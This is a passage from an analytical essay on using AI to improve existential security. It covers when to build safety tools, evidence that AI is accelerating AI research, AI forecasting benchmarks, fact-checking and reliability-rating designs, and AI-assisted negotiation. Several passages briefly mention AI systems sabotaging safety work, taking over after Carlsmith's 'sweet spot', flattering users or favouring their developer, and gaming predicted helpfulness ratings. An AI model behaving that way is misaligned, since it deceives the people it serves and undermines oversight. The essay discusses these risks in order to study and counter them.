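Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that coming first may not be enough, because a tool must arrive early enough for others to build on it. A new method of detecting viruses, for example, protects nobody until laboratories have bought the equipment and trained their staff. If that takes six months, protection arrives in time in only 25% of the imagined cases, instead of 50%. A three-month speed-up still adds 12.5 percentage points, raising the figure to 37.5%, but most of the cases end badly even then. Helping people adopt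 the tool faster could achieve as much as finishing it sooner.

### A window between useful and dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also asked when AI should do this work, in an essay published in the same month as the Forethought papers, *AI for AI Safety* (March 2025). He was concerned only with misaligned AI, and he wanted to use AI to strengthen what he called three security factors:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely.
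- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it.

AI can help with all three, for instance by doing alignment research, forecasting risks, or negotiating and monitoring an agreement to slow down.

Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. In the safety loop, people use AI that is still safe to strengthen the security factors, which then lets them use more capable AI safely. He wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research remains limited by human labour, he expects disaster unless the safety problem is fairly easy or developers hold back a great deal. However, a pause in capabilities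 also denies the safety loop better AI.

The best time for this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the defences against it. Leaving everything to superintelligence means starting after this period has ended, when AI may be able to take over and people have to rely on it choosing not to. Starting much too early is also a mistake, and Carlsmith worries that people might waste time on something that would be much easier after one more improvement in AI.

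The sweet spot may begin earlier for some purposes than for others. Carlsmith suggests that AI may become useful for coordination at a lower capability level than for alignment research. Better defences against AI would also extend the sweet spot, and AI could help build them.

Carlsmith is unsure whether people will be able to use the sweet spot. It may not exist, if any AI capable enough to transform safety work can also take over. It may pass too quickly to matter. Or people may fail to get useful safety work from the AI, for example because they cannot judge its quality or because the AI sabotages it. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety group, are more pessimistic. By his account, they think humanity should first enhance human intelligence and then let the enhanced people solve alignment. They reject both the all-or-nothing view's optimism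 about later AI and much of the case for using AI on the problem sooner.

If society can manage only a limited slowdown, Carlsmith sees an argument, though not a decisive one, for saving it for the sweet spot, when each extra month would allow a great deal of AI work on safety. However, an early slowdown might make a later one easier by giving governments and companies practice, and people have good reason to distrust a developer who races toward dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down at the last moment.

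A commenter on the essay objected that its picture is too simple, partly because each developer has its own capability level and safety limit. Carlsmith replied that he had given up some detail for simplicity. The objection matters in practice because a careful company that pauses in the sweet spot may not stop a careless one from passing through it.

Carlsmith's agreement with Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt is not independent support for their proposal, because he discussed the sweet spot with Cotton-Barratt. He also described the perspective in their forthcoming paper as "quite similar" to his own.

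### How much of the window is left?

By late 2026, AI was speeding up AI research by a large but disputed amount. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks, seeing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

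The published evidence is mainly an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it.

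Readers cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up.

A doubling of progress may require a much larger change in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much larger. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

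1. Progress comes from more computing power in training and from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If methods used to supply half of all progress, for example, they must now improve three times as fast. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour speeds up, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Methods that improve two to three times as fast therefore need four to nine times as much labour.
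3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra arrived at roughly tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside.

Anthropic's employees informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. But the estimate is very sensitive to its starting point. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give only about a threefold increase in labour. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess that AI made the company's staff only about 1.55 times as fast. Models improved between the two estimates, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

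OpenAI's AI agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to assign, so these percentages do not measure how much of all research AI could do.

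AI has probably reached Carlsmith's sweet spot for some kinds of work, including coding and well-defined experiments. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

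The remaining time could be short. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up produces the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. According to Anthropic's more guarded *When AI builds itself*, AI that designs its own successor without people does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. Such a slowdown would be one way to stay in the sweet spot for longer.

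Faster progress makes each month more valuable. If it halved the gaps in the earlier illustration, so that the remedy came at most six months before or after the danger, a three-month speed-up would reverse the order in 25% of cases instead of 12.5%. It also leaves less time to gain those three months. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate, or a tool that people would take three years to trust, may no longer be worth starting as preparation for an intelligence explosion expected next year. The best projects would then be those that produce results within months. Outsiders who build protective tools also start somewhat behind, because AI companies use stronger models internally than they sell.

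### Will people and organisations set the pace?

The evidence for acceleration comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, but research also involves other kinds of work. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic would not mean eight times as much research, because other work becomes the bottleneck. If coding takes up half of a project and the other half cannot go any faster, even instant coding only doubles the pace. Not all of his colleagues agree with his model. The limit would disappear if AI could do the other half too.

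Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a broader objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research. But they expect the speed of its effects on the world to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones.

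METR's findings do not refute this, since scores on well-specified tasks can improve twice as fast while hospitals, ministries and armies change as slowly as ever. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, many dangers will also develop more slowly, and a few months will less often determine whether the remedy arrives before the danger. That would weaken the argument that small speed-ups matter. It would not support the all-or-nothing view, because slow organisations are one of the main reasons to start early. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

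Slow adoption may also protect people less than it seems to. A ministry needs rules, budgets and training before it can use AI for defence, while a small group of attackers needs almost none of these. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks could cause a similar imbalance, because it is much easier to check whether a computer break-in has worked than whether advice on a new treaty is wise. If AI improves mainly where success is easy to measure, some dangers could arrive quickly while tools for better judgement lag behind. Carlsmith's essay includes a version of this worry, that the abilities needed for safety work will come much later than those needed to automate capabilities research. People who wait for general progress in AI to supply every remedy are assuming that the useful abilities will arrive in time.

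## What would epistemic tools do, and how well do they work?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt gave three examples of epistemic tools: AI forecasting, AI for collective epistemics (the ways a society shares information and decides what to trust) and AI for philosophy. The evidence for them varies widely. Forecasting systems compete in public tournaments, and AI fact-checking can build on a large system that already runs on social media, but AI for philosophy is still little more than a suggestion.

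### What makes a forecast good?

A forecasting tool takes a question about the future, such as whether two countries will be at war by June, and returns a probability. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hoped mainly for forecasts of new technologies and their strategic effects, which would give people time to prepare. A government that expects engineered viruses to become cheap to make in two years can start stockpiling masks now.

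A single forecast is hard to judge, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Over many forecasts, people can check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But if someone knows that half of the events in a set will happen, they can be perfectly calibrated by saying 50% every time, without showing which events are more likely. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

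Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five events, of which four happen, and 20% for the other five, of which one happens | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 100% for Ben's first five and 0% for the rest | 0.20 |

Ben has eight small errors of 0.2 and two large ones of 0.8, so his score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Cleo sorted the events exactly as he did but scored worse because she was overconfident. Exaggerating never improves the expected score under this rule. Someone who believes the probability is q and announces p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. This makes forecasting a convenient skill to train in AI, because forecasts can be graded objectively against what happens.

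Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggested, in a single sentence, that a trusted system with a strong record could align rivals' expectations. For example, two companies might be racing for a prize worth 100, with racing costing each of them 15. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, which cannot be true of both, each expects to net 55 from racing and turns down an equal split worth 50. If both believed a system that gave each a 50% chance, each would expect to net only 35 and would take the split. The idea fails if one side thinks it has information that the system lacks, or if it distrusts whoever runs the system, and a good record on elections may not settle either doubt.

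### Have the machines caught up?

When Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt published their paper in March 2025, superforecasters, psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually good forecasting records, still clearly beat the best language models on ForecastBench, a test of questions about future events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. It projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

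It happened slightly sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

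Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the best specialised systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench's index and superforecasters scored 68.9. Ordinary people scored 62.8 and unmodified language models just over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. A forecaster who always answers 50% would score 50 and a perfect one would score 100, so superforecasters and machines are both closer to guesswork than to perfection.

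Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human score dates from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The AI systems also answer different questions from the ones the humans answered. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its statistical method for comparing the two grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

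The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem by giving the same questions to both sides in the same season. A team of ten professionals competes with a team of the ten best bots, which cannot see the professionals' answers. One typical question from spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question, where zero is a draw and a negative number means that the professionals did better:

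| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the last two gaps is statistically significant. Individual professionals still have a small edge. They took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest where people and bots compete directly, forecasters had given bots a 15% chance of winning the summer season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

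Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction sites, where a crowd has already produced a probability, and forecasters see that number. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) compared each of 527 entries with simply repeating the crowd's number. On these questions, 442 entries did significantly worse than the crowd, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored about 68 when they saw the crowd's number. Without it they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time.

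The baseline models lack the specialised systems' research tools, so this does not show that the best AI forecasters are copying crowd estimates. The Metaculus results suggest that they do more than that, although a bot that searches the web may find a crowd's estimate elsewhere. The finding is still worrying for existential security, because there may be no crowd estimate for an unfamiliar danger.

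If AI systems only match human forecasters, their main advantage is price. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040, but a human team would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. People can now afford forecasts on questions that nobody would have hired a team to answer.

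It is less clear whether AI will become better than people at forecasting. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from pure chance. The results so far fit their prediction, but they also fit the possibility that AI is still improving and has only just reached the human level.

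### Questions with no precedent

Tournament questions mostly concern familiar kinds of events and resolve within months. Someone trying to reduce existential risk would rather know when a new weapon will become possible and whether a given treaty would prevent its use. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) describes three ways such questions are harder.

One difficulty is that forecasting questions are often conditional, such as how likely a result is if a government adopts a policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement, and that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

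Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead policymakers, because they want to know about causes. Suppose rival countries mostly sign arms treaties when they are close to war. War could then be more likely after a treaty than without one, even if every treaty makes war less likely. A forecaster can deal with this by holding the background conditions fixed, but ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. A machine could easily work through them all, which would be impractical for a person. The Institute is testing whether this approach works in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

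The last difficulty is forecasting AI itself. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Early in the summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found.

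These misses deserve extra weight because the whole case for urgency depends on the pace of AI. A tool with the same bias would lead governments to think they had more time than they did. However, the misses are not independent, because one mistake about the trend can produce a wrong answer to every question that depends on it. AI progress sped up after 2024, and Todd had hedged between the faster trend and a return to the slower one. He says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to did not think AI was a special case.

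Leaders of AI companies made more accurate forecasts than superforecasters in this period and were only slightly too optimistic. But they have a commercial interest in optimism, so they would be poor guides if progress slowed.

People may also reject forecasts they dislike. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, verified by cryptographic checks on data centres, and got answers of 1% and 2.2%. He kept supporting efforts to bring one about, reasoning that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, and even a 1% chance can be worth pursuing if enough is at stake. But he admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they really conflicted with his worldview.

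### Superforecasting on demand

Forethought has since developed the short descriptions in the 2025 paper into a series of more concrete designs, introduced in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). The epistemic designs cover collective epistemics, strategic awareness, and "angels-on-the-shoulder", which are personal tools for making better decisions. The other designs concern coordination and privacy.

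The design closest to existing technology is "ambient superforecasting", which would make a good forecast as easy to get as a web search. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes roughly these steps:

1. A user types an ordinary question, such as how good British AI will be in two years.
2. The system turns it into several precise questions that somebody could later settle. One might be whether a British company will have a model among the ten best on a named benchmark.
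3. For each precise question, a model trained for forecasting looks up similar past cases, searches for other relevant information and estimates a probability.
4. The system translates the results back into plain language, explains how they may differ from what the user had in mind, and warns the user if its record on such questions is weak.

The second step can fail without anyone noticing. Britain might use AI very well in its hospitals without having a leading model, so even a perfectly calibrated answer about benchmarks could mislead a health minister. The warning in the last step is also hard to provide. Forethought notes that current models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training, and that past cases help least on some of the most important questions. It recommends publishing where a system does well and badly, since people who trust the system too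 much could make worse decisions than before.

A related tool would automate scenario planning. AI models would play the main actors in a situation, another model would act as "game master" and determine the results of their choices, and the system would run the scenario hundreds of times. This may help people think of possibilities they had missed. But if the game master is wrongly biased towards leaders backing down under pressure, for example, that error will affect every run, and the resulting percentages will look far more reliable than they are. Scenarios are also harder to learn from than forecasts that resolve next month, because a scenario about 2030 cannot be checked until then.

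Forethought also proposes automating open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. A reader could select any reported action by a company or government and get a page on the likely motives behind it. But the information people most want is often private, and such a tool would give powerful actors another reason to be selective about what they reveal.

Harford points to a drawback of automating all of this. Planning exercises are valuable partly because they bring experts and decision-makers together to think in a structured way, and a minister who only reads "7%" misses that thinking. Tetlock and his colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

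### Notes that opponents accept

Tools for collective epistemics take a claim somebody has already made and return a correction, missing context or a judgement of how reliable the claim is. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hoped that AI fact-checking would help people keep track of what is reliable and prevent coordination failures caused by trusting the wrong source.

The best existing model is Community Notes on the social network X, which began under the name Birdwatch, as Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*, recall. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win. The algorithm instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In simplified form, it explains each rating as a sum:

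rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The algorithm works out all of these values from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to label volunteers as left-wing or right-wing. Only the note's helpfulness, the part of its ratings not explained by its slant, counts towards publication.

Suppose raters give a note 1 if they find it helpful and 0 if they don't. The average is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous but fall into two camps, with positions +1 and −1. If everyone in the first camp gives a partisan note a 1 and everyone in the second gives it a 0, the equation fits with a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.2. If both camps give another note 0.8 on average, the equation fits with a slant of zero and a helpfulness of 0.5. With a publication threshold of 0.4, only the second note appears. The result is the same if nine tenths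 of the raters belong to the first camp, even though the partisan note would then have the higher plain average, 0.9 against 0.8.

Agreement between opponents is good evidence that a note is fair, but it doesn't guarantee that the note is true. A note can pass because both camps share a false belief, and a correct note may never appear if one camp refuses to accept it. The method therefore works best on matters such as faked photographs, and less well on the disputes that divide people most. A false post can also spread while a note waits for human ratings.

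AI could help with speed. By December 2025 the first notes written by bots had appeared on X, where humans rate them in the same way as any other note. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics takes this as proof that bots can write notes people find helpful, at least for some kinds of misleading post. It gives no success rate, so the evidence is encouraging but thin. The experiments in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories suggest that AI can correct people effectively when its goal is accuracy, but a two-line note is a much weaker intervention than a conversation.

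Forethought would like to extend such notes to the whole internet. AI models would write them and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so a note could appear before the real ratings came in. This would save hours but weaken the safeguard that those ratings provide. A bot that learns to get high predicted ratings might write notes that only resemble helpful ones, and nobody would know until people had rated them.

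The cost of checking is small for anything with a large audience. Forethought guesses that a post takes about 1,000 tokens to check and annotate, which costs one to ten cents with a good model. A related design, which highlights manipulative rhetoric as people read, is far more expensive. An hour's reading might cover 30 pages of 20 sentences each. Five model calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens per call, would use 3 million tokens and cost from one dollar to hundreds of dollars. The highlighting could catch problems that checks on single claims miss, such as a misleading choice of true facts, but at those prices it makes sense only for important or widely read texts.

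### Keeping score of speakers

Community Notes deals with one post at a time. With "reliability tracking", Forethought proposes to rate the people and organisations who make the claims. A browser tool would show their record on a given topic, with a health warning for those who are often wrong. It would work like this:

1. The system collects a public figure's past statements.
2. It picks out specific claims, dates them and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
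3. A language model checks facts against primary sources, predictions against later events and promises against what the person did.
4. The system combines the results into a separate rating for each type of claim, and lets users inspect the method. It might show, for instance, that a chief executive describes existing products accurately but habitually promises new ones too early.

The main benefit would come from changing what people say. Suppose a politician gains 10 units from a false claim and loses 40 if exposed. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected gain from lying is 6. If a tool raises the chance to 50%, lying brings an expected loss of 10. Forethought describes societies as settling into high or low honesty, much as they settle into high or low corruption, and hopes that easy checking could tip a society into high honesty. Gaining power by manipulating people would then be harder,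 and society would more easily notice which actions risk a catastrophe.

The calculation assumes that exposure hurts the politician. If supporters excuse their own side's falsehoods, a better record of them changes little. Unreliable public figures would also have a strong incentive to attack the ratings or set up rival ones.

There are technical problems too. Many public claims are vague, and Forethought's best guess is that the system should average over the plausible meanings. In disputed fields, users might choose which sources to trust, but then each camp could end up with its own ratings. People might delete old mistakes or retreat into safe, boring statements, so the system would also have to track deletions and reward interesting claims. People with bad ratings might also sue.

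Sample size limits how precise such ratings can be. Somebody who is right 70% of the time could easily score from 61% to 79% on 100 claims. With 1,000 claims the range narrows to 67% to 73%, but it widens again if the claims are divided by topic, because each topic has fewer of them. If the AI checker misreads one kind of claim, checking more claims won't remove the bias. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, so errors in judging claims seem a bigger obstacle than cost.

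AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) illustrates some of these difficulties. On 4 September 2026 it listed eleven predictions about AI, of which five had been settled, four as misses. One miss was a prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that verdict depends heavily on what counts as joining. The site also chooses the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Its 20% success rate is therefore weak evidence of the forecasters' general accuracy.

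Forethought would apply similar scrutiny to AI models. In a "flip test", an evaluator describes the same situation twice, changing only which company stands to benefit. If the model's answer is more favorable to its own developer, the difference measures its bias. The same method can reveal flattery if the evaluator changes the user's apparent opinion instead. Published results could help users who cannot tell from talking to a model whether it is misleading them. Another design, provenance tracing, would let readers follow a claim back through its citations to the original data and see how reliable each link is.

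### Philosophy without an answer key

The argument for using AI in philosophy is that humanity could avoid every obvious disaster and still make a terrible moral mistake. People in many past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. A civilisation with advanced AI might similarly misjudge whether digital minds can suffer, and create billions of them before realising its error. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that AI could help people reflect on such hard questions or work on them directly. They added that superintelligent AI with poor philosophical foundations might go badly wrong.

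AI for philosophy is the hardest of the three tools to check. Forecasts can be compared with what happens, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof, but no future event will settle the moral status of digital minds. Developers could train a model on philosophers' approval, but that might only teach it to write arguments that philosophers like. They can test whether its views are consistent, but consistent views can still be wrong. Because a brilliant mistake could look the same as a real discovery, this tool carries the greatest risk of persuading people of something false.

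A more modest tool would improve people's own reasoning and leave the conclusions to them. It could find the strongest objection to somebody's view, or point out that two of their principles conflict. "Reflection scaffolding", one of Forethought's angels-on-the-shoulder, is such a tool, a coach that asks questions to help people understand themselves and handle difficult situations. This approach gives up the prospect of AI settling the hard questions soon, but it lets users judge each step instead of taking the answer on trust.

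### Who will use them, and who will pay?

Vaintrob's worry about adoption applies to almost all of these designs. They do the most good when many people use them, but most people won't seek out a tool that tells them they are wrong. Alexander is pessimistic for a similar reason. Every day he sees well-informed people post claims that a quick check with a chatbot would have corrected.

Forethought mainly argues that most people could benefit from these tools without choosing to use them. Social networks and browsers could build them in, as X did with Community Notes, or experts could use them on everyone's behalf, just as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the first users of forecasting and intelligence tools. But an organisation may not buy a tool that would benefit it,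 because someone there has to stake their reputation on the purchase. An official who ignores a correct AI warning may escape blame more easily than one who acts on a false alarm.

The personal tools have a more direct appeal. Some people might want automated briefings before a decision, lessons tailored to their needs, or a "guardian angel" that warns them when they are about to do something they may regret. A recommender system that chooses what users will later be glad to have seen has to compete with feeds that keep people scrolling, and win users over when they would rather continue.

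Readers have also asked who would pay for work that passive users rely on. A ten-cent note that reaches 10,000 people costs a thousandth of a cent per reader, but every reader benefits whether or not they contribute, so few have a reason to pay. Software for attaching notes to any web page seems fairly easy to write, but somebody still has to moderate the notes and keep the service running. Where users have neither a way nor a habit of paying for such services, they may get only the platform's own version and one or two others.

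Forethought suggests selling reliability ratings of companies to financial firms that trade on those companies' statements, and a private version to employers who want to know whose predictions to believe. Such sales could fund early development, but a trading firm gains most from knowing what its competitors do not, so it will want to keep the ratings to itself. This conflicts with Forethought's view that tools for strategic awareness are most likely to do good if they are widely available.

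## What would coordination tools do, and how well do they work?

People who agree about a danger can still fail to act on it together. Two AI companies might both consider a race reckless but race anyway because neither trusts the other to slow down. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt gave automated negotiation, automated verification or enforcement of treaties, and AI for structured transparency as examples of coordination tools. Structured transparency reveals one agreed fact to another party while keeping the rest private. The tools address three obstacles to coordination, which are limited time, secrets, and promises that nobody can trust.

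### Why parties miss deals they would prefer

War is the most destructive example of a missed deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight when both could avoid the losses by settling beforehand. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

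More generally, suppose the first state would win a war with probability p, and that by fighting the first state would lose c₁ and the second c₂, measured as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace if the first state's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. War always causes some losses, so this range exists as long as the states can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling.

They may still fail to find it if both are too confident of winning, like the two companies racing for a prize. Comparing notes isn't enough to fix this. Each side has secrets about its weapons, its plans and its willingness to fight, and each can get a better deal by exaggerating, so neither can easily tell the other's true claims of strength from bluffs.

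Fearon's other main explanation for war is a commitment problem, where both sides would prefer a deal to war but one of them would later gain by breaking it. He was less convinced that wars happen because some prizes can't be divided, since states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the deal.

Coordination tools might help prevent wars caused by secrets and broken promises. They would do much less to prevent wars caused by irrational leaders, or by leaders who benefit from a war while their citizens suffer its harms, two causes that Fearon set aside.

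### Delegates that never get tired

Negotiators can miss a good deal even if they have no secrets, because each new proposal takes so much time. They usually manage only a few rounds, and they sometimes leave parties out to keep the talks manageable. Vaintrob described a different procedure:

1. Each party has an AI delegate that it trusts. The delegate knows the party's preferences and what it may tell the others.
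2. The delegates exchange proposals, and accept, reject or amend them, far more often than people could.
3. Each delegate takes the resulting deal back to its party and explains how it would affect the party's priorities.
4. The humans accept or reject the deal.

The extra rounds help most when there are many issues. Ten issues with three options each make 59,049 possible packages, of which human negotiators might discuss five. A larger package can also rescue a deal. A politician who dislikes a bill may support it if it also brings jobs to their district.

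Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* also describes a neutral AI mediator, run by a trusted third party, that would hear each side in confidence and look for a deal they would all like. Forethought concedes that current systems are not secure enough for high-stakes talks. It is also still unclear how to make an AI delegate serve its user's real interests instead of pleasing the user in the short term.

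In "fast facilitation", an AI briefly interviews between 3 and 300 people in private, maps where they disagree, and revises its proposals until most of them can accept one. Forethought considers this the most achievable of its coordination designs. "Background networking" would find people who could coordinate by matching what some want with what others offer. This requires very personal data, which becomes a tool for surveillance if too many people can see it. But if nobody can see it, criminals can use the system to find accomplices.

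### A mediator that keeps secrets

Suppose a seller will accept 60 or more for a machine and a buyer will pay up to 70, but neither knows the other's limit. The seller insists on 75, the buyer claims to have only 55, and both hold out until the talks fail. If each had told a mediator their true limit in confidence, the mediator could have proposed 65, and each would have gained 5.

Confidentiality protects each side from the other, but both still have a reason to lie to the mediator. If the mediator always splits the difference, a seller who reports a limit of 68 gets a price of 69 instead of 65. If the buyer also lies and reports 62, the limits no longer seem to overlap, and the mediator announces that no deal is possible.

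A cleverer pricing rule cannot fully solve this. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can produce every worthwhile deal under these conditions:

- Only the seller knows the seller's limit, and only the buyer knows the buyer's.
- The two limits are independent, and each could be anywhere within a range. The ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists.
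- Both parties act rationally, and neither will take part if they expect to lose by it.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.

The proof already assumes a mediator who keeps secrets perfectly. Any bargaining procedure can be replaced by a mediator who asks both sides for their limits in confidence, works out how each would have bargained, and imposes the same result. Neither side gains by lying, because the mediator already follows the strategy that side would have chosen for itself. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to study mediators to whom people tell the truth, and they showed that none of these can arrange every worthwhile deal.

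The reason is that making both sides honest costs money. One way to do it is to give each side the whole gain from the deal. If the seller would accept as little as 60 and the buyer would pay as much as 70, the buyer would pay 60 and the seller would receive 70. Neither could get a better price by lying, but somebody else would have to supply the missing 10.

If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's, so a seller's limit of 60 and a buyer's limit of 70 are too close. In one procedure that achieves this, both sides name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller's best strategy is to ask for 25 plus two thirds of their true limit, which is 65 here. The buyer's is to offer about 8 plus two thirds of their true limit, which is 55, so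 they do not trade.

In this example, the best procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get 84% of the total possible gain. Ordinary haggling may do much worse, so an AI mediator could have plenty of room to improve on it. If everyone knows that the seller would accept 50 and the buyer would pay 60, a fixed price of 55 always works.

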